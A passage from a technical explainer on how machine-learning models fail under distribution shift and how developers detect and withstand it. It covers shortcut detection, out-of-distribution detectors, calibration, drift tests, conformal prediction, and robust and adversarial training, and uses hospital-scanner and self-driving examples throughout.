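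A list of candidate cues can also make ordinary data more useful. *UNMASK* (2026) screens text classifiers by comparing examples where a cue is present but the correct label contradicts it with examples that lack the cue. At hospital A, this means comparing healthy patients whose scans carry the mark with healthy patients whose scans don't. Suppose 50 of 500 healthy patients have marked scans. The lesion model wrongly flags about 10% of patients in each group, while the mark model flags all 50 with the mark and none of the other 450. Both models have the same overall accuracy, but splitting the errors by the mark distinguishes them.

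The screen works only if a person or a tool has put the mark on the list and the data include cases where the mark and the diagnosis disagree. Even then, a higher rate suggests but doesn't prove that the model relies on the mark, because healthy patients sent to that scanner might look sicker in other ways. *UNMASK* therefore follows its screen with tests that change the text itself.

Explanations have exposed some faults that researchers had not planted. *The Clever Hans Effect in Unsupervised Learning* (2024) examined a model that had learned to represent X-rays without diagnostic labels. A method that explains why a model treats two images as similar showed that this model sometimes matched X-rays for the wrong reasons. Such successes show that experts can use explanations to find real shortcuts, but not how many they would miss. Experiments with planted cues are therefore more informative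 about reliability.

### When explanations change with the input

An explanation depends on the input, so it can change when the input does. For example, a model might output the larger of two numbers, the strength of the lesion and the strength of the mark. If the lesion scores 0.80 and the mark 0.79, the output is 0.80 and the gradient attributes it entirely to the lesion. If slightly different lighting raises the mark to 0.81, the output hardly changes, but the gradient now attributes it entirely to the mark. The Shapley values, with absent cues set to zero, barely change, with the lesion's falling from 0.405 to 0.400 and the mark's rising from 0.395 to 0.410.

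A shift can make this problem worse because training controls a network's outputs on the training data but barely constrains how they vary around unfamiliar inputs. The resulting gradient maps may still look normal. In 2020, Adebayo and colleagues gave pictures of clothing to a network trained on clothing and to another trained on handwritten digits. The two networks' gradient maps looked quite similar (0.70 on the study's similarity scale), and a person would probably have seen the outline of a shoe in both, but the networks' rankings of the pixels by importance were essentially uncorrelated.

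Gupta, Prasad and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Uncertainty-Aware Subset Selection for Robust Visual Explainability under Distribution Shifts*, studied explanations that pick out the most influential patches of a photograph. They scored each explanation by revealing the patches in order of importance and tracking the probability the model gave to its answer. A good explanation should raise that probability quickly. For a bird classifier, an existing method scored 0.73 on familiar photographs, 0.52 on a different collection of birds, 0.37 on distorted photographs and 0.31 on objects that weren't animals.

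Part of this fall may come from the model rather than the explanations. If the model is less confident about an unfamiliar image, the probability stays low even when every patch is visible, which limits the score. In another test, where a lower score is better, the researchers removed patches in order of importance. Lower confidence would also explain why the same method appeared to improve on unfamiliar birds in that test, from 0.027 to 0.017.

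Their own method adds random noise to the network's weights, with more noise for inputs further from the training data, and measures how sensitive the output is. It then favours patches on which the model is more certain. This raised the three scores under shift to 0.56, 0.38 and 0.35, which closed a small part of the gap. The method picks patches one at a time, with a formal guarantee that the chosen set achieves at least 63% of the best possible value of the method's own objective. The guarantee holds if each extra patch adds less as the set grows, a property the researchers assert for their objective. It doesn't cover whether the model used the chosen patches, or whether the method would choose the same ones on a slightly different image.

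Anani, Lorenz and colleagues (2025), in *Pixel-level Certified Explanations via Randomized Smoothing*, do offer a guarantee of stability. They add random noise to an image 100 times, compute an attribution map each time, and record whether each pixel ranks among the top K%, for instance the top 10%. If they can be 99.9% confident that a pixel would be in that group for more than three quarters of such noisy copies, they certify it as important. They certify unimportant pixels in the same way and leave the rest undecided. A certified pixel then keeps its status under any change to the image smaller than the radius

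R = σ × Φ⁻¹(τ)

where σ is the noise level, τ is the required share of noisy copies, and Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the cumulative normal distribution. With σ = 0.15 and τ = 0.75, the radius is about 0.10.

That is a very small change. The radius limits the square root of the sum of squared changes to all the pixel values in an image, and a typical colour image in the study has about 150,000 of these values. If they run from 0 to 1 and the change is spread evenly, each can change by about 0.00026, roughly a fifteenth of the smallest brightness step in an ordinary digital photograph. Fog or a new scanner would change an image far more. The certificate also applies to the smoothed map that combines the noisy copies, not to the original method's map.

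A stable attribution need not be faithful. A program that highlighted the centre of every image would be perfectly stable but would reveal nothing about the model. Anani and colleagues found a similar problem when they computed gradient and guided backpropagation maps at the last layer of one network that encodes position. Both methods produced nearly constant grid patterns with very high certification rates. To test whether these patterns were meaningful, the researchers combined four images of different classes into one and measured how many of the certified pixels fell on the class being explained. Both methods performed at about chance level.

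Yet deleting the pixels that these maps marked as important sharply reduced the model's confidence, which would normally count as evidence of faithfulness. The researchers suggest that the grid-shaped holes disrupted the image without removing relevant content. Another check is to damage the model and see whether its explanation changes. When Adebayo and colleagues replaced the upper layers of a trained network with random weights, maps from guided backpropagation and several related methods hardly changed, so those maps cannot have reflected what the upper layers had learned.

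### Models that a person can read

Developers can avoid many of these problems by using a model that is interpretable by construction. Suppose hospital A's model were a points score that gave two points for a lesion and three for the scanner's mark. An auditor would immediately see the three points for the mark, without needing a scan that carries it or any prior suspicion of it. This addresses the weakness that the 2022 experiments exposed.

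She would still have to recognise the shortcut. Points for the time of a blood test might look sensible to somebody who didn't know that the time reflects ward rounds. Mistakes can also be hard to find in a simple model. Adebayo and colleagues cite an earlier experiment in which people struggled to find them in linear models of house prices, even when they could see the coefficients.

The usual objection to simple models is that they are less accurate because, as Kshirsagar notes, they can't represent every pattern. How much accuracy they lose varies by task, and a developer can measure it by training a simple model and a flexible one. But a held-out test at hospital A may exaggerate the loss, because a flexible model would score higher there by using the mark. A fair comparison also needs data from hospital B.

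Images and video are a more serious obstacle. A points score works when each input has its own meaning, as blood pressure does. The hand X-rays in the 2022 study had 299 by 299 pixels, or 89,401 inputs. A person could in principle read a score with one weight per pixel, but the weights would mean little because the same pixel shows bone in one patient and background in another. A two-megapixel colour camera at 30 frames a second produces about 180 million numbers every second.

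One compromise is to have a network estimate concepts that specialists already use, such as a narrowed joint, and use a readable rule to combine the estimates. A doctor can inspect the rule and correct a concept the network got wrong. Specialists must first label examples of each concept. For their TCAV tests, Adebayo and colleagues used 325 radiologist-labeled images per concept.

But the network that estimates the concepts is still opaque. If hospital A's sickest patients go to one scanner, the network may learn to report a narrowed joint partly because it detects that scanner's mark. The final rule would list only legitimate medical signs, and the shortcut would be hidden in the network. When the inputs are a handful of clinical measurements, then, there is a good case for starting with a readable model and requiring evidence before replacing it. For scans and road scenes, a readable final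 rule is useful but covers only part of the system. A developer would still have to add the mark to a scan and check whether the network reports a narrower joint.

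## How can a system tell that conditions have changed?

A car that meets a horse-drawn carriage on a motorway has to recognise one strange image within a fraction of a second, so it needs *out-of-distribution detection*, which scores one input at a time. If a hospital's new scanner makes every image slightly sharper, no single scan looks strange, and staff would have to compare many old scans with many new ones to find the change. For this they need a *two-sample test*, which checks whether two sets of data could plausibly have come from the same source.

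Monitoring usually has to work without the correct answers, because a car must act before they are known and a hospital may wait months for them. Mougan Navarro (2025), in *Model Monitoring in the Absence of Labeled Data via Feature Attributions Distributions*, distinguishes monitoring before a prediction reaches its user, when nobody knows whether it is right, from monitoring afterwards, when the answer often becomes available.

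### Flagging one unusual input

Most detectors leave the trained model as it is and compute a score from the numbers it produces for an input. The simplest score is the model's confidence, meaning the highest probability it gives to any class. A network computes a raw score z for each class and converts the raw scores into probabilities:

p(c) = exp(z_c) / Σ_k exp(z_k)

With raw scores of 5, 1 and 0 for lorry, car and bicycle, the model gives "lorry" a probability of 98%. With scores of 1, 0.5 and 0, the top probability is 51%, and a detector that flags anything below 70% would flag the image.

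This conversion loses information. Raw scores of 0, −4 and −5 also give "lorry" 98%, because subtracting the same amount from every score leaves the probabilities unchanged. Yet the lower scores may mean the image only weakly resembles a lorry. *Energy* detectors keep this information by taking the logarithm of the sum of the scores' exponentials, which is about 5 for the first set of scores and about 0 for the second.

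Other detectors measure how far an input lies from the training data. They compare *internal features*, the list of numbers that a network's last layers use to choose a class. If an input has features h and a class has average features μ, the *Mahalanobis distance* between them is

D = √[(h − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (h − μ)]

where Σ records how much the features vary in the training data and how they vary together. When the features are uncorrelated, the formula divides each difference by that feature's standard deviation before combining them. A difference of 6 is therefore large for a feature with a standard deviation of 2 and small for one with a standard deviation of 12. Distances can fail when the internal features leave out whatever makes an input unusual. A network that learned to tell lorries from cars may have features for wheels and windows but none for horses.

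Developers build an *ensemble* by training several networks separately and averaging their probabilities. In experiments by D'Amour and colleagues, copies of a network disagreed far more often on unfamiliar images than on ordinary ones, so disagreement can be a warning. If five networks give "lorry" probabilities of 95%, 90%, 60%, 30% and 20%, the average is 59%, even though two of them are nearly certain. But an ensemble gives no warning when all its members rely on the same shortcut. Five models that had all learned the scanner's mark at hospital A would still agree at hospital B.

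To compare detectors, researchers often set the threshold so that a detector accepts 95% of familiar images and then measure what share of unfamiliar images it also accepts. This figure, FPR@95, is 0% for a perfect detector and 95% for one that guesses. Rozumnyi, Suchánek and colleagues (2026), in *Fi-ImageNet-1k*, ran 21 detectors on a strong image classifier called EVA02-L. These are the best results on five collections of unfamiliar images:

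| Collection | Best FPR@95 | Best detector |
|---|---|---|
| iNaturalist plants | 1.2% | ViM (features and raw scores) |
| NINCO | 16.9% | Mahalanobis++ (features) |
| ImageNet-OOD | 18.8% | NECO (features) |
| IN1k-OOD | 48.2% | NAC (features) |
| Fi-ImageNet-1k | 65.0% | Mahalanobis++ (features) |

The last collection, which is new, contains 655 images that ImageNet had labelled as one of its 1,000 classes although they belong to none of them. One example is a Denison barb, a small freshwater fish, labelled as an electric ray. These images are unusually hard because human checkers had already missed the errors, so 65% is not an estimate of how often a detector would fail on a typical road. Some of the older collections include images that do belong to a known class, which makes detectors look worse than they are. NINCO and ImageNet-OOD avoid most of this problem because their creators inspected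 every image.

*Near* out-of-distribution inputs resemble the known classes, while *far* ones differ greatly in content. *Towards Open World Detection* (2025) describes this distinction as standard in out-of-distribution benchmarks. *BootOOD* (2025) reports that detectors added after training often stop improving on near inputs. This is a concern in medicine because a rare disease that looks like a common one is probably more dangerous than an obviously unrelated image, which any radiologist would notice.

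The table also overstates the performance a developer can expect, because it shows the best detector for each collection, chosen after the results were known. A developer has to choose one before knowing what inputs the system will meet, and four different detectors came top across these five collections. Moving to another field adds uncertainty. *Unified Multi-Layer Subspace Modeling for Cross-Domain OOD Detection* (2026) had to retune detectors for its medical and industrial benchmarks because most had been developed on everyday photographs.

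Rozumnyi and colleagues also tested models that match images with text. They gave each model the 1,000 known class names and thousands of names for other things, then flagged images that matched the other names better. The best model had an FPR@95 of 51.2%, which fell to 6.0% when they supplied the 522 correct names for the unfamiliar objects. With the right names, the model could evidently distinguish most of these objects from the known classes, but a developer can't list everything a system will encounter.

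A detector with a good FPR@95 can still raise too many false alarms to be practical, because FPR@95 is measured at a threshold that rejects 5% of familiar images. At 30 frames a second, that is an average of 1.5 false alarms a second on an ordinary road. If one frame in 1,000 is unfamiliar, a detector with an FPR@95 of 65% flags 4,995 familiar frames and only 35 unfamiliar ones in every 100,000. Loosening the threshold would reduce the false alarms, but the detector would then miss more unfamiliar frames.

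### Does confidence fall when accuracy does?

Ovadia, Nado and colleagues (2019), in *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?*, found that a model's confidence often doesn't fall in step with its accuracy, which makes it an unreliable warning sign by itself. They tested image classifiers on 80 distortions (16 types at five strengths), and both accuracy and calibration got worse as the distortions grew stronger. Most of the methods they tried on handwritten digits also gave confident answers to images that weren't digits.

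One standard repair was *temperature scaling*, which divides every raw score by a single number T before converting the scores to probabilities. Developers choose T using held-out data. With T = 2, the raw scores 5, 1 and 0 become 2.5, 0.5 and 0, and the probability of "lorry" falls from 98% to 82%. Suppose the model is right about 82% of such images in clear weather. If fog cuts its accuracy to 60% but leaves the raw scores much the same, the reported probability will stay near 82%, because developers chose T using clear images. Ovadia and colleagues found that temperature scaling worked well on ordinary test images but poorly under strong distortion, where ensembles did best. Five networks provided most of the benefit. A single network with twice as many filters did no better than a smaller one, so size alone didn't explain the benefit.

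Calibration under shift is now better, although it depends on the model and the shift. In *Where are we with calibration under dataset shift in image classification?*, Roschewitz, Mehta and colleagues (2025) trained 420 models on eight tasks with realistic shifts, such as new scanners and different patient populations. Models that started from a foundation model (a large network already trained on broad data) were better calibrated than models trained from scratch, on both familiar and shifted data. Ensembles also helped, especially when the researchers calibrated each member before averaging. For single models, adding a few images unrelated to the task to the calibration data helped most. However, better calibration under shift often came with worse calibration on familiar data.

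*Beyond Overconfidence* (2025) found that current image models stayed fairly well calibrated under shifts that badly affected older ones, and that their calibration improved under real-world shifts. This is partly because these models tend to be underconfident on familiar data. If a model reports 70% confidence and is right 80% of the time, a shift that lowers its accuracy to 70% makes it perfectly calibrated without changing its confidence. A shift that lowered its accuracy to 55% would leave it overconfident. Good calibration under one shift is therefore weak evidence that a model's confidence responds to change in general.

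Some recent models are still poorly calibrated under shift. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) tested geospatial models on images with added cloud. At one level of cloud, a model's expected calibration error was 0.400 before temperature scaling and 0.403 after it, a gap of about 40 percentage points between confidence and accuracy. Ensembles closed only part of such gaps. An output layer based on Gaussian processes roughly halved the overconfidence under heavy cloud, with similar accuracy. Developers who want to use confidence to detect changed conditions should test it on the kinds of shift the system is likely to meet.

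### Comparing old data with new

A batch of new data can reveal changes that no single case would. The *Kolmogorov–Smirnov test* compares one feature at a time. For every possible value, it compares the shares of old and new cases at or below that value, then reports the largest gap. If 40% of last year's patients were under 50 and 60% of this year's are, the gap there is 20 percentage points. At the usual 5% significance level, the gap has to exceed about 19 points with 100 patients in each group, but 0.9 points is enough with 50,000 in each. The test can therefore miss a serious change at a small clinic, and it will raise alarms about trivial ones at a large hospital network. A hospital that tests 100 features should also expect about five false alarms each time, unless it sets a stricter level for each test.

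Testing features separately misses changes in how they relate to each other. In *Explanation Shift*, Mougan, Broelemann and colleagues (2023) generated two features that were unrelated in the old data and had a correlation of 0.2 in the new data. Each feature's distribution stayed the same, and Kolmogorov–Smirnov tests on 50,000 cases detected no change. Comparing averages, which Kulinski and Inouye describe as the standard way to analyse a shift in tabular data, would also have missed it.

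A *domain classifier* can find such combinations. The developer labels each old case 0 and each new case 1, trains a classifier to tell them apart, and tests it on cases not used in training. The usual measure is the area under the curve, or *AUC*, which is the probability that the classifier scores a random new case higher than a random old one, counting a tie as half. An AUC of 0.5 means the classifier can't distinguish the two sets, and 1 means it separates them perfectly.

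Suppose night driving makes up 10% of a car's old images and 50% of its new ones, and nothing else has changed. The best classifier for telling new images from old gives night images a higher score than day images. If each pair has one random new image and one random old one, the new image is from the night and the old one from the day in 0.5 × 0.9 = 45% of pairs. In another 50%, both images are from the same time of day, so their scores tie and the pair counts half. The AUC is 0.45 + 0.25 = 0.70.

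An AUC near 0.5 can also mean that the classifier was too simple. A linear classifier would miss the change in correlation above, because it only adds up the two features and can't respond to their product. With few cases, an AUC of 0.55 may be noise. A developer can check by shuffling the "old" and "new" labels many times, retraining each time, and counting how often the AUC is at least that high.

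### Changes that reach the model

A domain classifier trained only on inputs flags any change it can detect, including changes in features the model does not use. Mougan and colleagues reduce these false alarms by comparing attributions instead. They compute the model's Shapley values for new cases and for old cases it was not trained on. They then train a domain classifier, the *explanation shift detector*, to tell the two sets of attributions apart. If its AUC is about 0.5, the features affect the model's output in much the same way as before. If the AUC is higher, the detector's weights show which features' attributions it used to distinguish the sets.

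The method is easiest to follow with a linear model whose features are independent. The attribution of feature i is then

φ(i) = aᵢ(xᵢ − μᵢ)

where aᵢ is the feature's weight and μᵢ is its average in the old data. Take the model f = 3x₁ + 0·x₂, and suppose the correct answer really is 3x₁. In the old data x₁ averages 2, x₂ averages 5, and both follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1.

If x₂ rises by 1 in every new case, an input test raises an alarm. The explanation shift detector finds nothing, because x₂ has zero weight and so its attribution is zero before and after the change. If x₁ rises by 1 instead, its attribution rises by 3, provided the developer keeps using the old average, μ₁. If she recalculated μ₁ on the new data, it would also rise by 1 and the attribution would not change.

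Now suppose the inputs stay the same but the correct answer changes from 3x₁ to 2x₁. The model is wrong by x₁ on each input, or 2 on average, but its inputs, attributions and outputs have not changed. No method can detect this kind of concept drift without the new answers. The table gives the AUC for each case.

| What changes | AUC on inputs | AUC on attributions | Model's errors |
|---|---|---|---|
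| x₂ rises by 1 | 0.76 | 0.50 | Unchanged |
| x₁ rises by 1 | 0.76 | 0.76 | Unchanged |
| Correct answer becomes 2x₁ | 0.50 | 0.50 | Larger |

Mougan and colleagues acknowledge this limit. An earlier workshop paper, also titled *Explanation Shift* (Mougan, Kasneci and colleagues, 2022), includes an example in which attributions change after concept drift, but the researchers compared the old model with a second one trained on the new answers. Someone who has those answers can measure the old model's errors directly.

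Attributions can also hide a change that matters. Suppose the correct answer is 3x₁ plus the amount by which x₂ exceeds 10. In the old data, x₂ almost never gets near 10, so a model that ignores it makes almost no errors. If x₂ later rises to an average of 12, the model's answers are too low by about 2. An input test would raise an alarm, but the explanation shift detector would not, because the model still ignores x₂. Developers therefore have reason to run both and to investigate large changes even in inputs the model ignores.

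The method can detect some changes that tests on single features miss. In the correlation example, Mougan and colleagues trained a model to predict the product of the two features. Each feature's attribution is then roughly half the product, whose average rises from 0 to 0.2 when the correlation rises. Tests on the attributions easily detected the change. A test on the model's outputs should detect it too, since the output is the product. In another example, one feature's contribution rises and the other's falls by the same amount, so the attributions and inputs change but the distribution of outputs stays the same.

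Mougan and colleagues trained a model on 2014 census records from California to predict whether a person's commute takes more than 20 minutes. They then compared its attributions on those records with its attributions on records from 2018. The detector found the smallest difference for California and the largest for Puerto Rico, where citizenship status contributed most to the difference. This shows where the model behaves differently, but not whether it makes more mistakes there.

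### Which changes do harm?

A change does harm only if it makes the model's answers worse, and the size of the change is a poor guide to whether it will. In the table above, the model used x₁ and x₁ changed, but the answers stayed right. Decker, Thon and colleagues (2024) note in *Explanatory Model Monitoring to Understand the Effects of Feature Shifts on Performance* that Amazon's and Google's machine learning platforms offer attribution monitoring, but that nobody knows when changes in attributions reliably indicate a loss of performance. Checking whether an important feature has shifted can also mislead, because the model may be robust to that shift.

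Their own method tries to estimate the harm directly. It pairs each new case with an old one so that the total distance between partners is as small as possible, a calculation known as *optimal transport*. It assumes that partners have the same correct answer, so it gives each new case its partner's label. The method then changes some of the new case's features back to its partner's values, recomputes the model's loss (a measure of error), and uses Shapley values to divide the rise in loss among the features.

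For example, suppose a camera's images have a much brighter sky than before, and a speck of dirt on the lens covers part of a pedestrian. The loss is 1 minus the probability the model gives to the right answer. It is 0.10 in the old image, 0.10 with only the brighter sky, 0.50 with only the speck, and 0.60 with both. The Shapley values are 0.05 for the sky and 0.45 for the speck, so the speck accounts for nine tenths of the increase in loss, even though it covers perhaps 1% of the image and the sky covers half. An engineer would therefore clean the lens before considering retraining.

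The estimate depends on the borrowed labels. Decker and colleagues prove that if the shift changes the probabilities of the correct answers by at most ε for matched cases, and the loss lies between 0 and 1, the estimated average loss is wrong by at most 2ε. With ε = 0.05, that is 0.10, as large as the loss on the old image in the example. The bound also assumes that the cases are matched correctly. Dirt on a lens fits these assumptions quite well because it doesn't change what is in front of the camera, but a redefined diagnosis doesn't fit them because it changes which answers are correct.

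To test the method, the researchers added eight kinds of corruption to four sets of small images. They undid the shift in groups of features and checked whether the loss fell by as much as the method predicted. The correlation between predicted and actual falls ranged from 0.25 to 0.82, while comparing a model's attributions before and after the shift gave correlations of at most 0.32. In a second test, they removed the 5% of features to which the method attributed the most damage and retrained the model. Only 20% of the damage from the shift remained on clothing images, but 96% remained on chest X-rays. All the corruptions were artificial and left the correct labels unchanged, as the method assumes, so the tests favoured it.

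When a hospital or car maker can get the correct answers for some new cases, checking a small sample may detect a change with less work. If a model was 90% accurate and is right on only 140 of 200 newly labelled random cases, its accuracy has fallen to 70%, give or take 6 points. The explanation methods can then help find the cause.

### A guarantee that depends on stable conditions

*Conformal prediction* turns a model's output into a set of possible answers, with a guarantee about how often the set contains the right one. In the *split* version, the developer keeps back n labelled cases that the model didn't train on, called the calibration set. She gives each a score s(x,y) that is high when the model fits the correct answer badly, such as 1 minus the probability the model gave it. For an error rate α, she computes

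k = ⌈(n + 1)(1 − α)⌉

where the brackets mean rounding up, and takes the k-th smallest score as the threshold q. (If k is larger than n, the set has to include every answer.) For a new input x, the prediction set is

C(x) = {y : s(x,y) ≤ q}

With 99 calibration scans and α = 0.1, k is 90. If the 90th smallest score is 0.7, the set for a new patient contains every diagnosis to which the model gives a probability of at least 0.3. The guarantee is

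P(correct answer is in C(x)) ≥ 1 − α

The proof needs only one assumption about the data, *exchangeability*, which means that the old cases and the new one are equally likely to appear in any order. The new patient's score is then equally likely to take any place in the ranking of all 100 scores. It has at least a 90% chance of falling in the lowest 90 places, where it can't exceed the threshold. The model's probabilities don't have to be accurate, although a poor model will produce sets too large to be useful.

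Distribution shift breaks this assumption, because scores may tend to be higher under the changed conditions. The guarantee also covers only the average over all cases. Suppose a pedestrian detector's prediction sets contain the right answer for 95% of day images and 45% of night images. With 90% day images, the average is 0.9 × 95% + 0.1 × 45% = 90%, which meets the guarantee. When half the images are night images, the average drops to 70%.

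Reweighting can repair this if the shift is a covariate shift. Each calibration case gets a weight w(x), the frequency of such inputs in the new data divided by their frequency in the old. A night image gets 0.5/0.1 = 5 and a day image gets 0.5/0.9, or about 0.56. The new threshold is the smallest q for which

Σ w(xᵢ) over cases with sᵢ ≤ q ≥ (1 − α) × [Σ w(xᵢ) over all calibration cases + w(x)]

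where the last term is the new input's own weight. If every weight is 1, this gives the original threshold. With the correct weights, it restores the guarantee of 90%, usually by making the sets larger.

Developers rarely know the weights exactly, but a domain classifier can estimate them. A classifier trained on equal numbers of old and new images should give a night image a 5 in 6 chance of being new. Those odds are 5 to 1, so the image gets a weight of 5. With estimated weights, the guarantee is only approximate. Reweighting also makes the threshold less stable, because the threshold then depends heavily on a few cases. With these weights, a calibration set of 900 day images and 100 night images gives a threshold about as stable as one from 360 equally weighted images.

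For label shift, a developer can weight the calibration scores by how common each answer has become. But reweighting cannot help with inputs that never occurred in the calibration set, such as the first horse-drawn carriage, because there are no scores to reweight. It also cannot generally correct for concept drift, because the calibration scores measure errors against answers that may no longer be correct.

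## Can a model be trained to withstand change?

A monitor can warn a car that it has entered fog, but the car still has to recognise pedestrians. Developers would therefore like a model that keeps working when conditions change. Ordinary training doesn't aim for this. It looks for the weights w with the lowest average loss on n past examples:

min over w of (1/n) Σ ℓ(xⱼ, yⱼ; w)

Here ℓ is the loss on one example. Inputs that are rare in the training data contribute little to the sum, so a model can do badly on them and still have a low average loss. Developers can change the training data, replace the average with a worst case, or add a penalty for relying on unstable cues.

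### Training for the worst case

Suppose one pedestrian detector errs on 1% of day images and 10% of night images, and another errs on 3% and 4%. With nine day images for every night image, their overall error rates are 1.9% and 3.1%, so ordinary training prefers the first. *Distributionally robust* training minimises the worst expected loss over a set U of possible distributions:

min over w of max over Q in U of E_Q[ℓ(x, y; w)]

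The developer chooses U. In *group DRO*, she labels groups in the training data, such as day and night, and U contains every possible mix of them. The loss on a mix is a weighted average of the group losses, so it can't exceed the loss on the worst group. Group DRO therefore selects the second detector, whose error rate stays at or below 4% for any mix of day and night. The 4% limit doesn't cover snow if none of the groups include snow.

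Despite this protection, the second detector makes more errors overall than the first unless more than a quarter of the images are taken at night. The National Academies committee warns that a single robust model may be so conservative that it performs poorly, and suggests research on mixing several models or switching between them. A car that used the first detector by day and the second at night would err on 1.3% of images, fewer than with either alone. If it chose the wrong detector for a random 10% of images, its error rate would be about 1.5%. The rate could be higher if it chose wrongly mainly on difficult images, such as those taken at dusk.

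### Broader data and stable cues

Collecting more varied data is often the simplest remedy. *WILDS* (2020), a benchmark of ten datasets with realistic shifts, includes a model that identifies land use in satellite images. Trained on earlier years and tested on later ones, the model was right 32.3% of the time in its worst region. Adding some later images to the training set raised this to 48.6%, so much of the shortfall came from the training data rather than from the later images being harder.

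*Data augmentation* alters existing images to create variety, for example by cropping them or changing their colours. *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* (2020) describes it as "feature removal", because a model learns to ignore whatever the alterations vary. At hospital A, covering the corner of every scan would remove the scanner's mark. But augmentation can remove real evidence. Random colour changes could hide a sign of skin cancer, so the developer has to know which features don't matter.

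Other methods try to find stable cues by comparing *environments*, such as different hospitals. *Invariant risk minimisation* (IRM) penalises internal features if the best way to predict from them differs between environments. Suppose that, in the training data, 90% of scans with the mark show disease at hospital A but only 50% do at hospital B, while 90% of scans with a lesion show disease at both. IRM should then favour the lesion. But if the mark predicted disease equally well at both hospitals, because each sent its sickest patients to the scanner that prints it, IRM would not penalise it.

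*CORAL* penalises differences between environments in the averages of a model's internal features and in how those features vary together. CORAL and IRM can both penalise a good cue. Suppose only 10% of patients at hospital C are ill, but lesions appear in the same proportions of ill and healthy patients as at hospital A. Lesions then appear in 50% of scans at A and 18% at C, so CORAL penalises the lesion feature. The chance of disease given a lesion is 90% at A and 50% at C, so IRM penalises it too. Yet this is only label shift, which a developer could correct with Bayes' rule. More generally, *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* points out that each method assumes some kind of stability across environments, an assumption nobody can test in advance.

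### What fair comparisons found

The same work introduced DomainBed, a common test for these methods. The researchers trained 45,900 networks with nine methods on seven collections of images, hiding one environment at a time for testing. Ordinary training averaged 67.0% accuracy, CORAL 67.2%, IRM 66.0% and group DRO 65.5%. No method beat ordinary training's average by more than one point under any of the three rules the researchers used to choose settings. Ordinary training also outperformed all previously published results, which the researchers attribute partly to a larger network, strong data augmentation and careful tuning.

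On one collection, of coloured digits, IRM's advantage depended on how the researchers chose the settings. The relation between colour and the correct answer differed between environments, which is the problem IRM is meant to solve. When the researchers chose settings using data from the training environments, IRM scored 51.8% and ordinary training 52.0%. When they used data from the hidden environment, IRM scored 70.2% and ordinary training 58.5%. IRM could apparently produce a better model, but a developer without labelled data from the new conditions would not have known which version to pick.

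*WILDS* found much the same with more realistic shifts. The first column of scores in the table below is for familiar hospitals or cameras, or for the average online comment. The animal scores are F1 scores, which combine missed cases and false alarms and here count rare and common species equally. The other scores are percentages of correct predictions.

| Task and shift | Ordinary, before shift | Ordinary, after | CORAL, after | IRM, after | Group DRO, after |
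|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tumours in tissue slides, new hospital | 93.2 | 70.3 | 59.5 | 64.2 | 68.4 |
| Animals in photographs, new cameras | 47.0 | 31.0 | 32.8 | 15.1 | 23.9 |
| Toxic comments, worst demographic group | 92.2 | 56.0 | 65.6 | 66.3 | 70.0 |

Group DRO helped with comments because the researchers knew which groups were rare and could give them more weight. CORAL and IRM also helped with comments, but only because the researchers' versions showed the model more examples from the minority groups. The tumour scores varied by six to eight points between training runs, so the ranking in that row isn't reliable. The drops in performance in the table are larger than a developer should expect in general, because the researchers left out datasets on which a real shift did little harm.

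Varied training data may also have made scores after a shift more consistent between training runs. On most of the *WILDS* datasets, scores varied only slightly more between runs after a shift than before it, unlike in the experiments by D'Amour and colleagues. The *WILDS* researchers suggest this may be because they trained on several environments and chose models using a separate set of shifted data.

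### Small attacks and heavy snow

*Adversarial training* prepares a model for small changes chosen by an attacker. It minimises the loss after the most damaging change δ within a size limit ε:

min over w of E[ max over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε of ℓ(x + δ, y; w) ]

In each round of training, the program searches for a change to the input that raises the loss, then adjusts the model's weights to lower the loss on the changed input.

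Tiny changes to an input can matter because their effects add up, as a linear score shows. Suppose an image has 150,000 values between 0 and 1, each with a weight of 0.001 or −0.001. An attacker who shifts every value by 0.03 in the harmful direction lowers the score by 150,000 × 0.001 × 0.03 = 4.5. That could cut a logistic model's probability from 95% to 17%. Random shifts of the same size would mostly cancel out and typically move the score by about 0.01.

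Adversarial training discourages a model from adding up many weak cues, which lowers accuracy if those cues help on ordinary images. In *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning*, Robey (2024) trained two networks on small photographs, varying the weight given to robustness relative to accuracy on unaltered images. In both networks, more weight on robustness raised accuracy under attack and lowered it on unaltered images.

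Heavy snow changes an image far more than a typical ε allows, and in a different pattern. Robey, Hassani and Pappas (2020), in *Model-Based Robust Deep Learning*, replaced the small change with a learned model of natural variation. Their generator G takes an image and eight numbers, δ, and redraws the scene in different conditions, such as snow or haze. It learns from unlabelled images taken in both conditions, by separating what an image shows from the conditions in which it was taken. Training then minimises

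(1/n) Σ max over δ in Δ of ℓ(G(xⱼ, δ), yⱼ; w)

where Δ is the range of settings the generator can use. In the version they tested on road signs, the program tries ten random sets of values of δ for each batch of images. It keeps the set with the highest loss, then trains on those redrawn images and the originals.

The road-sign images came in six levels of severity, from 0 (clear) to 5 (a blizzard, in the case of snow). The generator learned from unlabelled images at levels 0 and 2, and the classifier trained on labelled clear images. The ordinary and adversarial classifiers also had labelled images from level 2. These are the percentages of signs each read correctly at level 5:

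| Condition | Ordinary | Adversarial | Model-based |
|---|---|---|---|
| Snow | 60.9 | 61.8 | 70.7 |
| Haze | 47.5 | 53.4 | 70.1 |
| Loss of colour | 78.8 | 64.9 | 89.4 |
| Rain | 66.9 | 60.5 | 74.8 |

Adversarial training helped in haze, made little difference in snow, and worsened performance in rain and when colour faded. Robustness to small attacks therefore doesn't guarantee robustness to weather. *An Investigation of Visual Foundation Models Robustness* (Gupta and Passerone, 2025) also treats distribution shift, distorted inputs and adversarial attacks as separate requirements. Model-based training did best in all four conditions with fewer labels, but it still misread almost three in ten signs in the heaviest snow.

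A second comparison is less convincing. Robey and colleagues compared their method with AugMix, which adds random standard distortions during training, on everyday images with artificial corruptions. AugMix was more accurate in fog (29.1% against 24.6%), but scored about 1% or less on three other corruptions. Random guessing among the 50 classes would score 2%, so something may have gone wrong with the AugMix models.

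Model-based training also requires examples of the new condition, or a milder version of it. Training the generator for longer produced more robust classifiers, but nothing guarantees that a generator's images are realistic. If a generator erased a faint tumour while imitating a new scanner, the classifier would learn to diagnose cancer from healthy-looking tissue. A developer who then tested the classifier on images from the same generator might not notice the error.

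### How robust are large pretrained models?

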